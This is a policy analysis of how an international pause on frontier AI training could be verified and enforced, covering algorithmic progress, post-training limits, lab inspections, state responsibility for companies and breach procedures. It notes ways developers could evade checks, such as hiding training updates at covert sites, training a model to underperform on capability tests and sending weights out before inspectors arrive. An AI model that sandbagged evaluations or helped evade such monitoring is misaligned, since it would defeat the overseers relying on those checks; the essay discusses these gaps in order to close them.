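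Khrushchev ended up worse off too. His boasts helped justify an American buildup that the Soviet Union couldn't match for years, and he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to compensate. An AI company's chief executive might exaggerate for a more ordinary reason, such as raising money. If the rival government responded by ordering more chips or preparing to resume training, the company's own government would see real preparations and might respond in turn.

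### What an announcement should trigger

The strictest rule would treat any announcement of a forbidden project as a breach. It would give the earliest warning, but one company's boast could end the pause. Governments would have to police their companies' statements as well as their actions.

The parties could instead treat announcements only as grounds for consultation. The rival could ask whether a plan was funded, what the chips were for and whether the government had approved it, and the answer would be due within, say, 14 days. This rule would have handled Stargate well. It would work badly if a government declared that it no longer considered itself bound, because the rival would have to keep consulting while the other side prepared to train.

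A combination of the two is better. Ambitions, plans and orders would lead to consultation, while a repudiation by the government itself would count as a breach, much as it does under treaty law. The agreement would need to say who can repudiate it and how. A government can easily leave doubt about whether it has repudiated a commitment, as Eisenhower did in December 1959 when he announced that the United States was free to test but would give notice first, and as Trump did in 2025 when he ordered nuclear weapons to be tested "on an equal basis". After an ambiguous statement from a national leader, the rival could ask for written clarification within a few days and treat the statement as a repudiation only if the government confirmed it. Silence would be harder to interpret, but the parties could agree that a government that twice failed to answer had broken its duty to consult.

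Rules about model releases also affect what developers reveal. If a high score counted as a breach, a developer that had improved a model legally, but wasn't sure it could convince a foreign inspector, would have good reason not to release it. The rival would then lose some of its best evidence. Such a rule would also affect the two countries unequally, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models for anyone to examine, while the leading American developers mostly keep theirs secret.

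The parties could require developers to report every model above an agreed score, whether or not they release it, and treat failure to report as the breach. Reporting a model would lead only to an inquiry, and the developer could keep using the model in the meantime if it opened its training records. A cheating developer could still hide a model or train it to do badly on the tests. But if a whistleblower later revealed the model, the rival would only have to prove that it existed and exceeded the agreed score, not how or when the developer trained it.

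## Handling research, fine-tuning and inference during a training halt

AI can keep improving during a halt on large pre-training runs. Developers can still find better algorithms and data, post-train existing models, or use more computation each time they run one. They can do all of this on hardware the pause allows, and a rival watching from outside would see very little of it.

### Better algorithms and data

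The MIRI draft's figure, a threefold annual fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, comes from a study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. More recent estimates are mostly higher, and all are very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the fall at sixfold, with estimates ranging from no change to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an estimate of 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. The newest estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is about 2.5-fold, but it mainly concerns the computation needed to run a model, not to train one.

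The key factor in setting a treaty threshold is how quickly small training runs can match existing models. Distillation can make this happen fast. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability and took about 3% of the computation to train. Tenfold is therefore a reasonable working figure, but negotiators should prepare for a larger one.

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what would take 10^24 × g^t FLOP today. After two years, that is equivalent to 9 × 10^24 FLOP if efficiency improves threefold each year, or 10^26 FLOP if it improves tenfold. Only the largest runs had passed 10^26 FLOP when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to divide the threshold by g^t. The last column shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster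 that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would take to reach the lowered threshold.

| Annual gain | What 10^24 FLOP buys after two years, in today's terms | Threshold that would hold capability constant | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (Tadepalli) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 230 days |
| 3× (MIRI draft) | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 161 days |
| 6× (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 40 days |
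| 10× (Epoch AI) | 10^26 | 10^22 | 14 days |
| 20× (MIRI) | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 4 days |

On the first day of the pause, the same cluster would need four years to reach the limit. Lowering the threshold therefore works only until the forbidden runs become small enough to run on clusters that inspectors can't find.

Algorithmic progress would probably be slower during a pause, because these rates come from years in which companies experimented freely and kept adding chips. Some methods save much more computation in large runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), switching from an older design to the transformer cut the computation needed about sixfold in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If most progress is like this, a cap on the size of runs also limits the gains from better algorithms. But Epoch AI warns that the paper's experiments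 stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and its conclusions about real models extrapolate five orders of magnitude beyond that.

The same effect could mislead an inspector. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10^25. An inspector who saw only the smaller-scale test would classify the method as harmless.

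Outsiders can observe little of this research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing whether an idea works at large scale takes many more chips, so inspectors are more likely to catch a project at that stage.

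### Post-training

Companies publish too little about how much post-training they do for anyone to reliably estimate its annual rate of gains. Individual gains have been large. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as big an improvement as the transformer. It also reports that OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

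A recent Chinese example gives an idea of the scale. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on models from the electronics company Xiaomi, puts the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger model at $2.6 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, that would rent 1.3 million hours on H100s:

1.3 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 40% ≈ 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 19 times the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23. Reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently than pre-training, so the true figure is probably lower, but the run would exceed the limit even at a tenth of the efficiency.

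More than half of that work would look like inference to an outsider. The model's attempts at tasks took 43.8% of the cost, grading them took 12.7%, and updating the parameters took the other 43.5%. A cheating developer could therefore generate and grade the attempts at a declared inference site and hide only the updates. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could do the updates for a run of this size in a little over three weeks, but the developer would have to keep sending the updated model back to the declared site. A rule that inference sites may run only registered models would prohibit this, but inspectors could enforce it only if they could tell which model the chips were running.

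A pause that limits only pre-training may also miss a growing share of the training developers want to do. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the most efficient share of computation to devote to reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. Those models are tiny, so the trend may not continue at the frontier.

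Some gains take almost no computation. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, combined two saved versions of a model from one finished run. The result was stronger than any version the run had produced, with no further training and no extra computation per query. A limit in FLOP would not restrict this, but the combined model would have new parameters and so a new fingerprint. The parties should therefore require developers to register every changed version of a frontier model before using it, however little computation the change took.

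### More computation at inference

Inference scaling improves results without changing the model, and it keeps getting cheaper. According to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold. Part of this comes from cheaper hardware. The main estimate that Tadepalli uses excludes that part and finds that the computation needed falls 3.2-fold a year. Averaging this with estimates from training gives 2.5-fold.

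If running a model became 2.5 times more efficient each year, a site with a fixed number of chips could run about six times as many copies of the same model after two years, or let each copy work six times as long. The site would look as busy from outside as before.

A general cap on inference would mostly hurt ordinary customers, and it may be unnecessary for now. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that if a model is dangerous only when it uses a great deal of inference, only large clusters can make it dangerous, and inspectors would already be watching those. But if a model is dangerous in ordinary use, inspectors would have to monitor very small clusters, because a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Barnett therefore argues that governments should halt training before anyone produces such a model, since nobody knows how to prove afterward that a developer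 has deleted every copy.

### Which research to restrict

A short pause can leave research unrestricted, because a cautious threshold can allow for the efficiency gains made in that time. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it improves 1.8 times in three months and 3.2 times in six. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to hold back AI for more than a few months.

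Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research into much better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train outside monitored sites, and better AI chips or ways to make them. A division of the technical body classifies this research as "controlled" or "banned". States must monitor controlled research and open it to review. They must prevent banned research and may not fund, host, teach or publish it. Research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease, remains unrestricted unless it also advances general abilities.

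The division may redraw the line between the classes as circumstances change. This lets it respond to unforeseen discoveries, but a laboratory's legal work could be banned overnight. Under the draft, researchers can ask the division for a ruling. The parties should add that a new ban applies only after written notice and gives laboratories a few weeks to wind down, so that neither government can accuse the other over work that was legal when it began.

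The draft is unclear about whether it bans improvements to inference. Article VIII mentions training methods, and the draft's definition of frontier methods excludes anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as better prompting. But the accompanying notes extend the ban to advances in inference algorithms. If a Chinese company greatly improved a model's results by running it differently, Beijing could cite the article to argue that this was allowed, and Washington could dispute that by citing the notes.

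The draft's whitelist is easier to enforce. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques the technical body has approved, so an inspector can compare the code with the list instead of judging whether an idea "significantly" raises capability. Using an unlisted technique would itself break the rule, and would also suggest that somebody had been doing restricted research.

A US ban on publishing research could fail in court. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an account of how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the government may treat privately developed nuclear information as secret from the moment someone writes it down.

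Even an imperfect ban could slow progress considerably. Scher guesses, very informally, that criminalizing frontier research would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold annual gain would become 1.26-fold at the 10% level (10^0.1), and after two years 10^24 FLOP would achieve only 1.6 times what it achieves today. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work, so a 90% cut in researchers would reduce new ideas by less than 90%. AI agents could also replace some of the missing researchers.

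### Ways to check a research limit

Scher catalogs 28 mechanisms for making sure that a state is respecting limits on research, and groups them by what they target:

| Target | Number | Examples | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants | Mostly existing methods; lie detectors are unreliable |
| Declared laboratories | 12 | Resident auditors, registration of research plans, code review by AI | Auditors and record-keeping have precedents; automated review needs safeguards against deception |
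| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training code for new methods, monitoring inference | Much of it needs further research |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research from being built or copied | Prevention more than verification; company security probably can't stop a capable state |

The mechanisms that would matter most for inference need the most work. AI companies already use software to flag forbidden requests, such as help with biological weapons, and could add AI research to the list. It would be much harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the software checks every request and that nobody can disguise one. Restricting chips to approved models raises the problem from the post-training example, because a chip would have to produce proof of which model it was running. The closest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music,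 has a poor record.

Governments could set up channels for whistleblowers almost immediately. Scher models these on a US program for reporting financial fraud. The program pays informants 10–30% of the penalties the government collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, the reward might also have to include asylum for the informant's family.

Secret data centers are the hardest problem in Scher's account. A covert project now needs both chips and rare experts, who can reveal it. Once AI can do the research itself, the project needs only chips. Reviewing code at declared sites would still limit the damage, because a project that secretly found a better algorithm could not use it on the large monitored clusters.

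### Foreign inspectors inside the laboratories

Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments need not wait for new technology. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Much of this material already exists because most AI companies log experiments and record what employees type. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most computation and question the people running them. They could also enforce detailed rules, such as how long an AI agent may work alone or which skills post-training may improve.

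Inspectors should rely on those logs more than on employees' impressions. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that included a staff survey on AI use. METR concluded that the survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. It also objected that the report did not account for the chance of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research. A trigger set at full automation would miss any such acceleration.

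One objection to inspections is that inspectors would learn trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies already leak them. Employees change jobs and publish papers, and a determined state can bribe insiders or break into networks, so a country that tried to race ahead would soon lose its secrets anyway. That is a fair point about widely known ideas, but theft takes time and misses some secrets, while an inspector with full access would miss very little. The country with the leading companies would give up more, and methods that reached the rival government could also reach a hidden project.

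To find hidden projects, Choussat and Khoja would rely on chip accounting, satellite images and electricity records. These could expose a large project but not a laboratory with eight chips. Whole-lab inspection is probably the best check that governments could quickly introduce on well-known companies, but it would do almost nothing about an undeclared state laboratory.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an American company post-trains a model to resist manipulation and finds that the training also made it much better at planning long projects. Choussat and Khoja would allow direct safety training, and the MIRI draft lets the technical body exempt safety evaluations even above the draft's main threshold. An exemption based only on purpose would invite abuse, since any laboratory can describe its work as safety research. The company should instead register in advance the data, the computation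 and the tests it will run before and after training. If the model's general abilities rose by more than an agreed amount, the company would have to seal the model and report the result. As with any high-scoring model, the company should be in breach only if it hides the result or continues to use the model, not for reporting it.

Training a narrow scientific model should also require notice. A Chinese institute might want to use 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the MIRI limit, to train a model that predicts how proteins fold. The run would pose little risk of producing a general-purpose AI. Inspectors could approve it and check that the training data matched the declaration. Secretly adding a large amount of general text or computer code should be a breach. Scher mentions that rules to prevent AI that can do AI research might limit code to 5% of the training data and set a maximum score on tests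 of research skill. In a run with as much training data as DeepSeek-V3's, 5% would be 740 billion tokens, so negotiators should cap the amount of code as well as its share.

The third case is an AI agent that does research on permitted chips. The company is only running an old model, which the pause allows, but the agent is designing better training methods. Tadepalli models whether such work could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. AI would have to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and each doubling of cumulative research effort would have to at least double what the same chips can do. Tadepalli estimates the second condition by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff, both on a logarithmic scale:

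0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

A value above 1 means acceleration, so this result is very close to the threshold. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability. A training halt would weaken the loop, because the company could not use the agent's discoveries in a large new model, but it would not stop discoveries from accumulating. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that some algorithmic progress may need no experiments, in which case inspectors would have no suspicious test runs to find.

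A company that tells AI agents to develop banned methods should be in breach, just as if it had hired people to develop them. Because intentions are hard to prove, the parties should also ban conduct that leaves a record, such as letting an agent start a training run without a named person's approval. Companies would have to give notice of large research jobs on permitted subjects. If an agent came across a banned method while doing something else, the company could report it through the secure channel that Article IX of the MIRI draft provides for accidental discoveries. The company would be in breach only if it concealed or used the method.

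Finally, suppose that someone anonymously posts an algorithm that cuts the computation needed for training by a factor of five. A government that deliberately published it would have broken the ban on sharing such research, but the parties may never learn who did it, and nobody can withdraw the method. They can still revise the limits without accusing anyone. The main threshold would fall by the same factor, from 10^24 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, which would have taken four years to reach the old threshold, could reach the new one in under ten months. Restoring the four years would also mean monitoring any cluster of more than three H100s. The parties should agree on this formula when they negotiate the pause. Otherwise, either could veto the cut while one of its companies was midway through a run that the old limit allowed.

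## Deciding when a state answers for firms, foreign compute and open weights

A pause would bind the American and Chinese governments, but companies do most frontier training. If a company secretly trained a forbidden model, the rival government would want to hold that company's government responsible. It often couldn't, because under general international law a state is not usually responsible for what private people and companies do. The company might not have broken international law either. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this point about human rights law, which binds states but does not yet oblige private developers to take precautions against an AI catastrophe.

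### What a state answers for by default

The default rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as binding custom. They attribute conduct to a state on several grounds, of which four matter most here:

| Ground | Whose conduct counts | Example in an AI pause |
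|---|---|---|
| State organs (Article 4) | Ministries, armed forces, courts, provincial and local governments | An army laboratory trains a forbidden model |
| Delegated authority (Article 5) | Companies and other bodies, while they use public powers that the law gives them | A company with legal power to inspect other companies' chips hides what it finds |
| Direction or control (Article 8) | Private people acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control | A ministry orders a company to carry out a run |
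| Later adoption (Article 11) | Private people whose conduct the state later accepts as its own | A government takes over a secretly trained model and uses it |

A state answers for its organs even when they disobey orders. Beijing could not excuse a training run at an army laboratory by proving that the generals had acted alone. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies this rule to autonomous systems that a military cyber command fields, so the state is responsible whether a person or a machine carried out the act. By the same reasoning, a state would answer for a training run that its army's AI agent started by itself.

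Attributing a company's conduct to a state is much harder, even if the state owns the company. After the Iranian revolution, a tribunal hearing American claims against Iran considered a seizure of property by the state oil company. It did not attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership of the company to direct the seizure.

The strictest test for control comes from the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had financed and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and helped plan their operations. The court held the United States responsible for that support, but not for the contras' abuses in general. To hold it responsible for those abuses, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control"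 of the operations in which the contras committed them. In 1999, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of "overall control", but that case concerned an organized armed force and one man's criminal guilt.

Under the effective control test, a government could subsidize an AI company, find chips for it and set national goals for it without becoming responsible for the company's secret training run. The other state would have to prove that officials directed or controlled that particular run. The evidence would be in private messages and conversations, which satellites can't detect.

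A state has a separate duty of due diligence, which requires it to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms by private people. The International Court of Justice held that when militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it, but that the occupation became Iran's own act after Ayatollah Khomeini approved it. In 2007 the court found that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had breached its duty to prevent it.

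Due diligence is a duty to make an effort, so a government that licensed AI companies, inspected them and punished offenders could miss a forbidden training run and still have complied. General international law probably does not already oblige states to stop large runs, so the pause would have to create that duty.

### Writing a broader rule

States may agree on stricter rules among themselves. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is an unusually strict example. Under Article VI, states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", including those of private companies, and must authorize and continually supervise those companies.

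The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 instead requires each state to make it a crime for anyone on its territory to do what the treaty forbids states to do, and to extend that law to its own citizens abroad. The United States did this with an act of Congress in 1998. But a private crime does not automatically put the state in breach. If a cult in a member state made nerve gas, as Aum Shinrikyo did in Japan in the 1990s, the other members would ask whether the state had passed the law and enforced it.

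The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues seems closer to the space treaty. Each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction, and may not permit any entity there to exceed the training limits. But "prevents" is weaker than it sounds. The Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent genocide, and in the Serbian case the court read that as a duty to do what they reasonably can, not to guarantee the result. A lawyer could also argue that a government does not "permit" a training run it doesn't know about.

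Drafters who want strict responsibility should therefore state explicitly that a party is in breach if anyone under its jurisdiction carries out a run above the limit, whether or not the party knew. They should also define jurisdiction to cover chips on the party's territory and companies based in or controlled from that territory, wherever those companies train.

### A company that defies its government

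Suppose an American company secretly trains a model with 10^26 FLOP despite a federal ban. By default, the run is not an act of the United States. China could complain only that the US government had been careless, and would have to show what a careful government would have done.

Under the strict clause, the United States is in breach as soon as the run passes the limit. China does not have to prove what American officials knew, and the US government has a stronger reason to watch its companies. But an honest government is in breach just as much as one that ordered the run, so the consequences should depend on what the government did before and after it found out.

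Space law has a mild precedent. In January 2018 the American startup Swarm launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket, although American regulators had refused permission because the satellites might be too small to track. Swarm later paid a $900,000 penalty. The United States bore responsibility for the satellites under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, but no government treated the launch as a reason to abandon the treaty.

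### A company that trains in a third country

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training its models on Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around American export controls, according to Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026). Chinese companies commonly rent chips abroad, and people in the data-center industry told Caijing that many train their models overseas and run them at home. This was mostly legal at the time because American rules controlled where the chips went rather than who used them remotely.

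*US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) reports a New York Times finding that companies with Chinese part-owners or customers had built at least 29 of the 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. ByteDance and Alibaba were among the customers. In the Malaysian state of Johor alone, contracted data-center capacity grew from under 400 MW at the end of 2023 to over 2.3 GW. A company that rented a tenth of that capacity and used it all for H100s would have about 164,000 chips and could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 18 days.

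If a Chinese company did this in Thailand during a pause, neither China nor Thailand would normally answer for it under the default rules. A rule based on territory alone would make Thailand responsible, but only if it had joined. The strict clause would also make China responsible, because the company is based there.

The MIRI draft deals with cross-border work more clearly for research than for training. Its rule against assisting banned research also covers work split among several countries. In an example from the draft's notes, a company in one country has an employee in a second who operates chips in a third, and each state must stop its own part. But the article on training refers only to entities "within its jurisdiction", so states could dispute whether a Chinese company's Thai subsidiary falls within China's. The negotiators should apply the research rule to training as well. They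 would also have to decide how far it reaches, including whether financing counts as assistance. Faisal reports that American investors had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with ties to China that build, supply and run data centers in the region. If financing counted, one forbidden training run in Thailand could put both Beijing and Washington in breach.

#### What Beijing could control

China could reasonably be expected to control some of this conduct. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and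 the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

A company that moved a restricted model to a Thai data center for more training might therefore have to tell Beijing first. A license would not make the run an act of China under the default rules, because permitting something is not the same as directing it. But it would make it hard for Beijing to deny knowing about the run. A company that trained a new model abroad with published methods might not need a license.

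The United States has been trying to close the same gap through export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for a bill that would treat remote access to controlled chips like an export, and sent it to the Senate. In November, the US government moved to tighten chip restrictions on the four Southeast Asian countries, as CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) explains. Nvidia then told local partners it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*.

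AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) describes Chinese companies trying to rent more foreign capacity before Washington could impose the new limits they expected. They would probably do the same before a pause that covered only chips located in China.

#### Providers, users and shared runs

The company that owns the chips and the one that rents them may blame each other for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations, since they are likely to notice them before an international inspector does. Under such a rule, a Thai provider would clear itself by promptly reporting a suspicious job. It would share the blame if its own records showed a run above the limit and it failed to report it.

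Daley notes that splitting a training run among companies or countries creates a problem of accounting and attribution. Suppose companies in three countries each contribute 4 × 10^23 FLOP to the same model. Each company stays below the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24, but together they use 1.2 × 10^24. A cumulative limit for each model would cover this too, if every state involved were responsible for the whole run. Otherwise, each state could truthfully say that its own company had stayed within the limit.

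### An ally outside the pause

If a US ally never joined the pause and a company there trained a frontier model, China would have the same complaint the Soviet Union had about French nuclear tests in 1960.

The default rules would give China very little protection if an American ally trained a model on chips supplied by the United States. A United Nations compilation on the articles explains that a state that helps another commit a wrongful act answers only for its help, while a state that directs and controls the other answers for the act itself. But both rules apply only to wrongful acts, and an ally that has not agreed to pause does nothing wrong by training a model. The United States could therefore probably supply the chips without becoming responsible under either rule.

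A duty not to assist would close most of this gap. The United States would be in breach if it, or a company under its jurisdiction, supplied chips, model weights, money or staff for the run. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants this duty to apply to people and companies wherever they go, so that a researcher who moved abroad to do banned work would risk arrest. The duty would cover a lot because American companies design most AI chips, but it would not cover chips that the ally already owned.

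The parties should also promise not to use any frontier model trained outside the pause. Otherwise, the United States could keep its own companies idle and rent the ally's model. The promise would greatly reduce the advantage Washington gets from the ally's run and give China less reason to treat the run as American. If the ally trained the model without American help, the two governments should consult about it, but the United States should not be in breach.

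Consultation would not make the model less dangerous, so it would be better for the ally to join the agreement. Under MIRI's proposal, countries that joined would get access to the members' computing clusters, and members would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out. The United States has more influence over its allies than China does, so the agreement could require it to use that influence. It would be difficult to judge whether the United States had tried hard enough.

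### A model that strangers improve

Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a strong model a month before the pause, and a year later people in a dozen countries have made it considerably better.

Under the default rules, China is not responsible, because publishing the weights broke no rule at the time and China does not control the strangers. Under the strict clause, each party is responsible for people under its jurisdiction who exceed the post-training limit (10^23 FLOP in the MIRI draft), so China is still not responsible for someone in Brazil.

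Neither approach deals well with many small improvements. If 200 people each post-train the model with 10^21 FLOP and build on one another's results, they use 2 × 10^23 FLOP in total, which is twice the limit. Adding up computation by model works for companies that plan a run together, but here the person who takes the total over the limit may not know how much the others used. Holding that person's government responsible would be arbitrary.

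It would be fairer to treat uncoordinated improvements like a leaked algorithm, as a reason to revise the limits rather than a breach by anyone. A government would be in breach if it organized or paid for the work, or if it let a company exceed the limit and publish the result as a volunteer project.

A developer and its government can still prevent the publication of new weights after the pause begins. The duty to report strong models should therefore apply before the weights are published, and a government that let a developer publish without notice would be in breach. China's draft export controls would not be enough, because they exempt technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

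### How a government clears itself

If a government is strictly responsible for its companies, it needs a way to show that a forbidden run was not its own doing. The government should bear the burden of proof, because it can get the company's records and the rival can't. Four steps would provide much of that proof.

The first is prompt disclosure. The MIRI draft sets no deadline for reporting a forbidden run, but three days would be reasonable. A report that comes before any accusation is good evidence of honesty, since a cheating government would rarely expose its own project. It would be very weak evidence if it came a day after the rival published satellite images.

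The government must also halt the run. The run may be over by the time anyone finds out, so this duty has to cover the trained model too. The government should seal or delete every copy and let inspectors check. If it keeps and uses the model, it has adopted the run as its own and should lose its defense.

The punishment has to outweigh what the company gained. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would rent for about $139 million at $2 an hour. A fine the size of Swarm's would be less than 1% of that. Taking away the company's chips and prosecuting the executives who ordered the run would deter much more. Trials can take years, so the rival should look for charges and a suspended license within weeks rather than convictions.

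Finally, the government should give inspectors access to the site, the logs and the engineers. The MIRI draft allows 24 hours for access to a suspected site after its executive council approves an inspection. Interviews are especially important because they could reveal whether officials knew about the run and ignored it.

### Whether one company could end the pause

Strict responsibility could make the pause very fragile. Suppose each country has 20 companies capable of a forbidden run, and each company independently has a 1% chance of carrying one out in a given year. The chance of at least one such run in either country is 33% in the first year and 70% within three years. If any breach let the rival resume training, the pause would probably collapse even though both governments were keeping it. A company that opposed the pause could also end it on purpose.

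But a state can be responsible for a breach without giving its rival the right to resume. The breach could oblige the government to take the four steps and make up for any advantage it had gained, for example by switching off some of its chips for a time. The rival could resume only if the government had ordered, hidden or adopted the run, or had failed to take the steps on time. The rival could respond to breaches between these two levels with lesser countermeasures.

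This leaves a loophole for a government that quietly encourages "rogue" companies and then clears itself each time. Even if it sealed the models, the engineers would keep what they had learned. The parties could therefore agree that a second forbidden run in the same country within two years would let the rival resume, regardless of how the government responded. On the assumptions above, an honest government would have about a 6% chance of triggering this rule in any two-year period. That risk is real, but much smaller than it would be if the first run ended the pause.

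## Investigating and ruling on a suspected breach

Suppose an informant tells American intelligence that a factory in western China houses 40,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, and satellite images then show cooling equipment that the factory doesn't seem to need. The Chinese government may have hidden a training cluster there, a company may have hidden one from the government, or the informant may be wrong. The pause needs a procedure for finding out which is true, so that Washington doesn't act on suspicion alone. Research on verification often covers this stage only briefly. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, treats detection as the endpoint and doesn't specify what should follow.

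### From the first question to publication

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets out a fairly detailed procedure in Articles X (inspections) and XI (disputes). The executive council, whose initial members are the United States and China, makes the important decisions by consensus.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline in the draft | How a party can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The accuser tells the accused, the council and the director-general | The accused acknowledges within 36 hours | Dispute whether the agreement covers the matter |
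| Clarification | The accused | 5 days | Answer a different question |
| Data exchange | The technical body gathers documents and holds closed sessions | None | Hand over records slowly or incompletely |
| Inspection | The council approves it, and the host opens the site | 24 hours after approval; none for the approval | Veto the visit or reject the inspectors |
| Finding | The council | None | Veto it |
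| Publication | Article XI assigns this to nobody | None | Insist on secrecy |

If Washington waited five days for an answer, the council approved an inspection at once and China took the full 24 hours to open the site, inspectors would enter the factory on the sixth day. By then 40,000 H100-equivalents, at 40% of peak speed, could have done 8 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times the draft's limit. Article X appears to let a party request an inspection without waiting for clarification, which would save most of that time, but the council would still have no deadline for its decision.

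During the 24 hours before entry, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This would make it hard to remove 40,000 chips, but it wouldn't stop an engineer from sending out the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The parties should therefore also agree to cut the site's outside data links during those 24 hours.

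Accusers can also abuse the procedure by asking questions too vague for any answer to settle. A notice should specify the place, the rule and the evidence that would clear the accused. If the accused doesn't supply that evidence by the fifth day, the case should go to inspection automatically. Limiting data exchange to three days and the finding to a week would close two of the other gaps.

### Four earlier bodies

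Governments have tried several ways of handling suspected breaches, and these differ most in what the accused can block.

| Body | Main deadlines | What the accused could block |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet Standing Consultative Commission | None for rulings | Every decision |
| New START commission | None for rulings | Every decision, though routine inspections needed no approval |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 10 days for clarification; 12 hours' notice of a challenge inspection | It has no vote on the inspection, but can delay entry while it negotiates access |
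| Iran deal's Joint Commission | 35 days of talks, then 30 days at the UN | Neither the complaint to the Security Council nor the return of sanctions |

#### The two consultative commissions

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission under their *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972) to handle questions about their first strategic arms agreements. Either side's commissioner could call a session. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* notes that the commission met at least twice a year and that its rules kept the proceedings private. It adds that American officials believed this privacy had helped both sides speak frankly.

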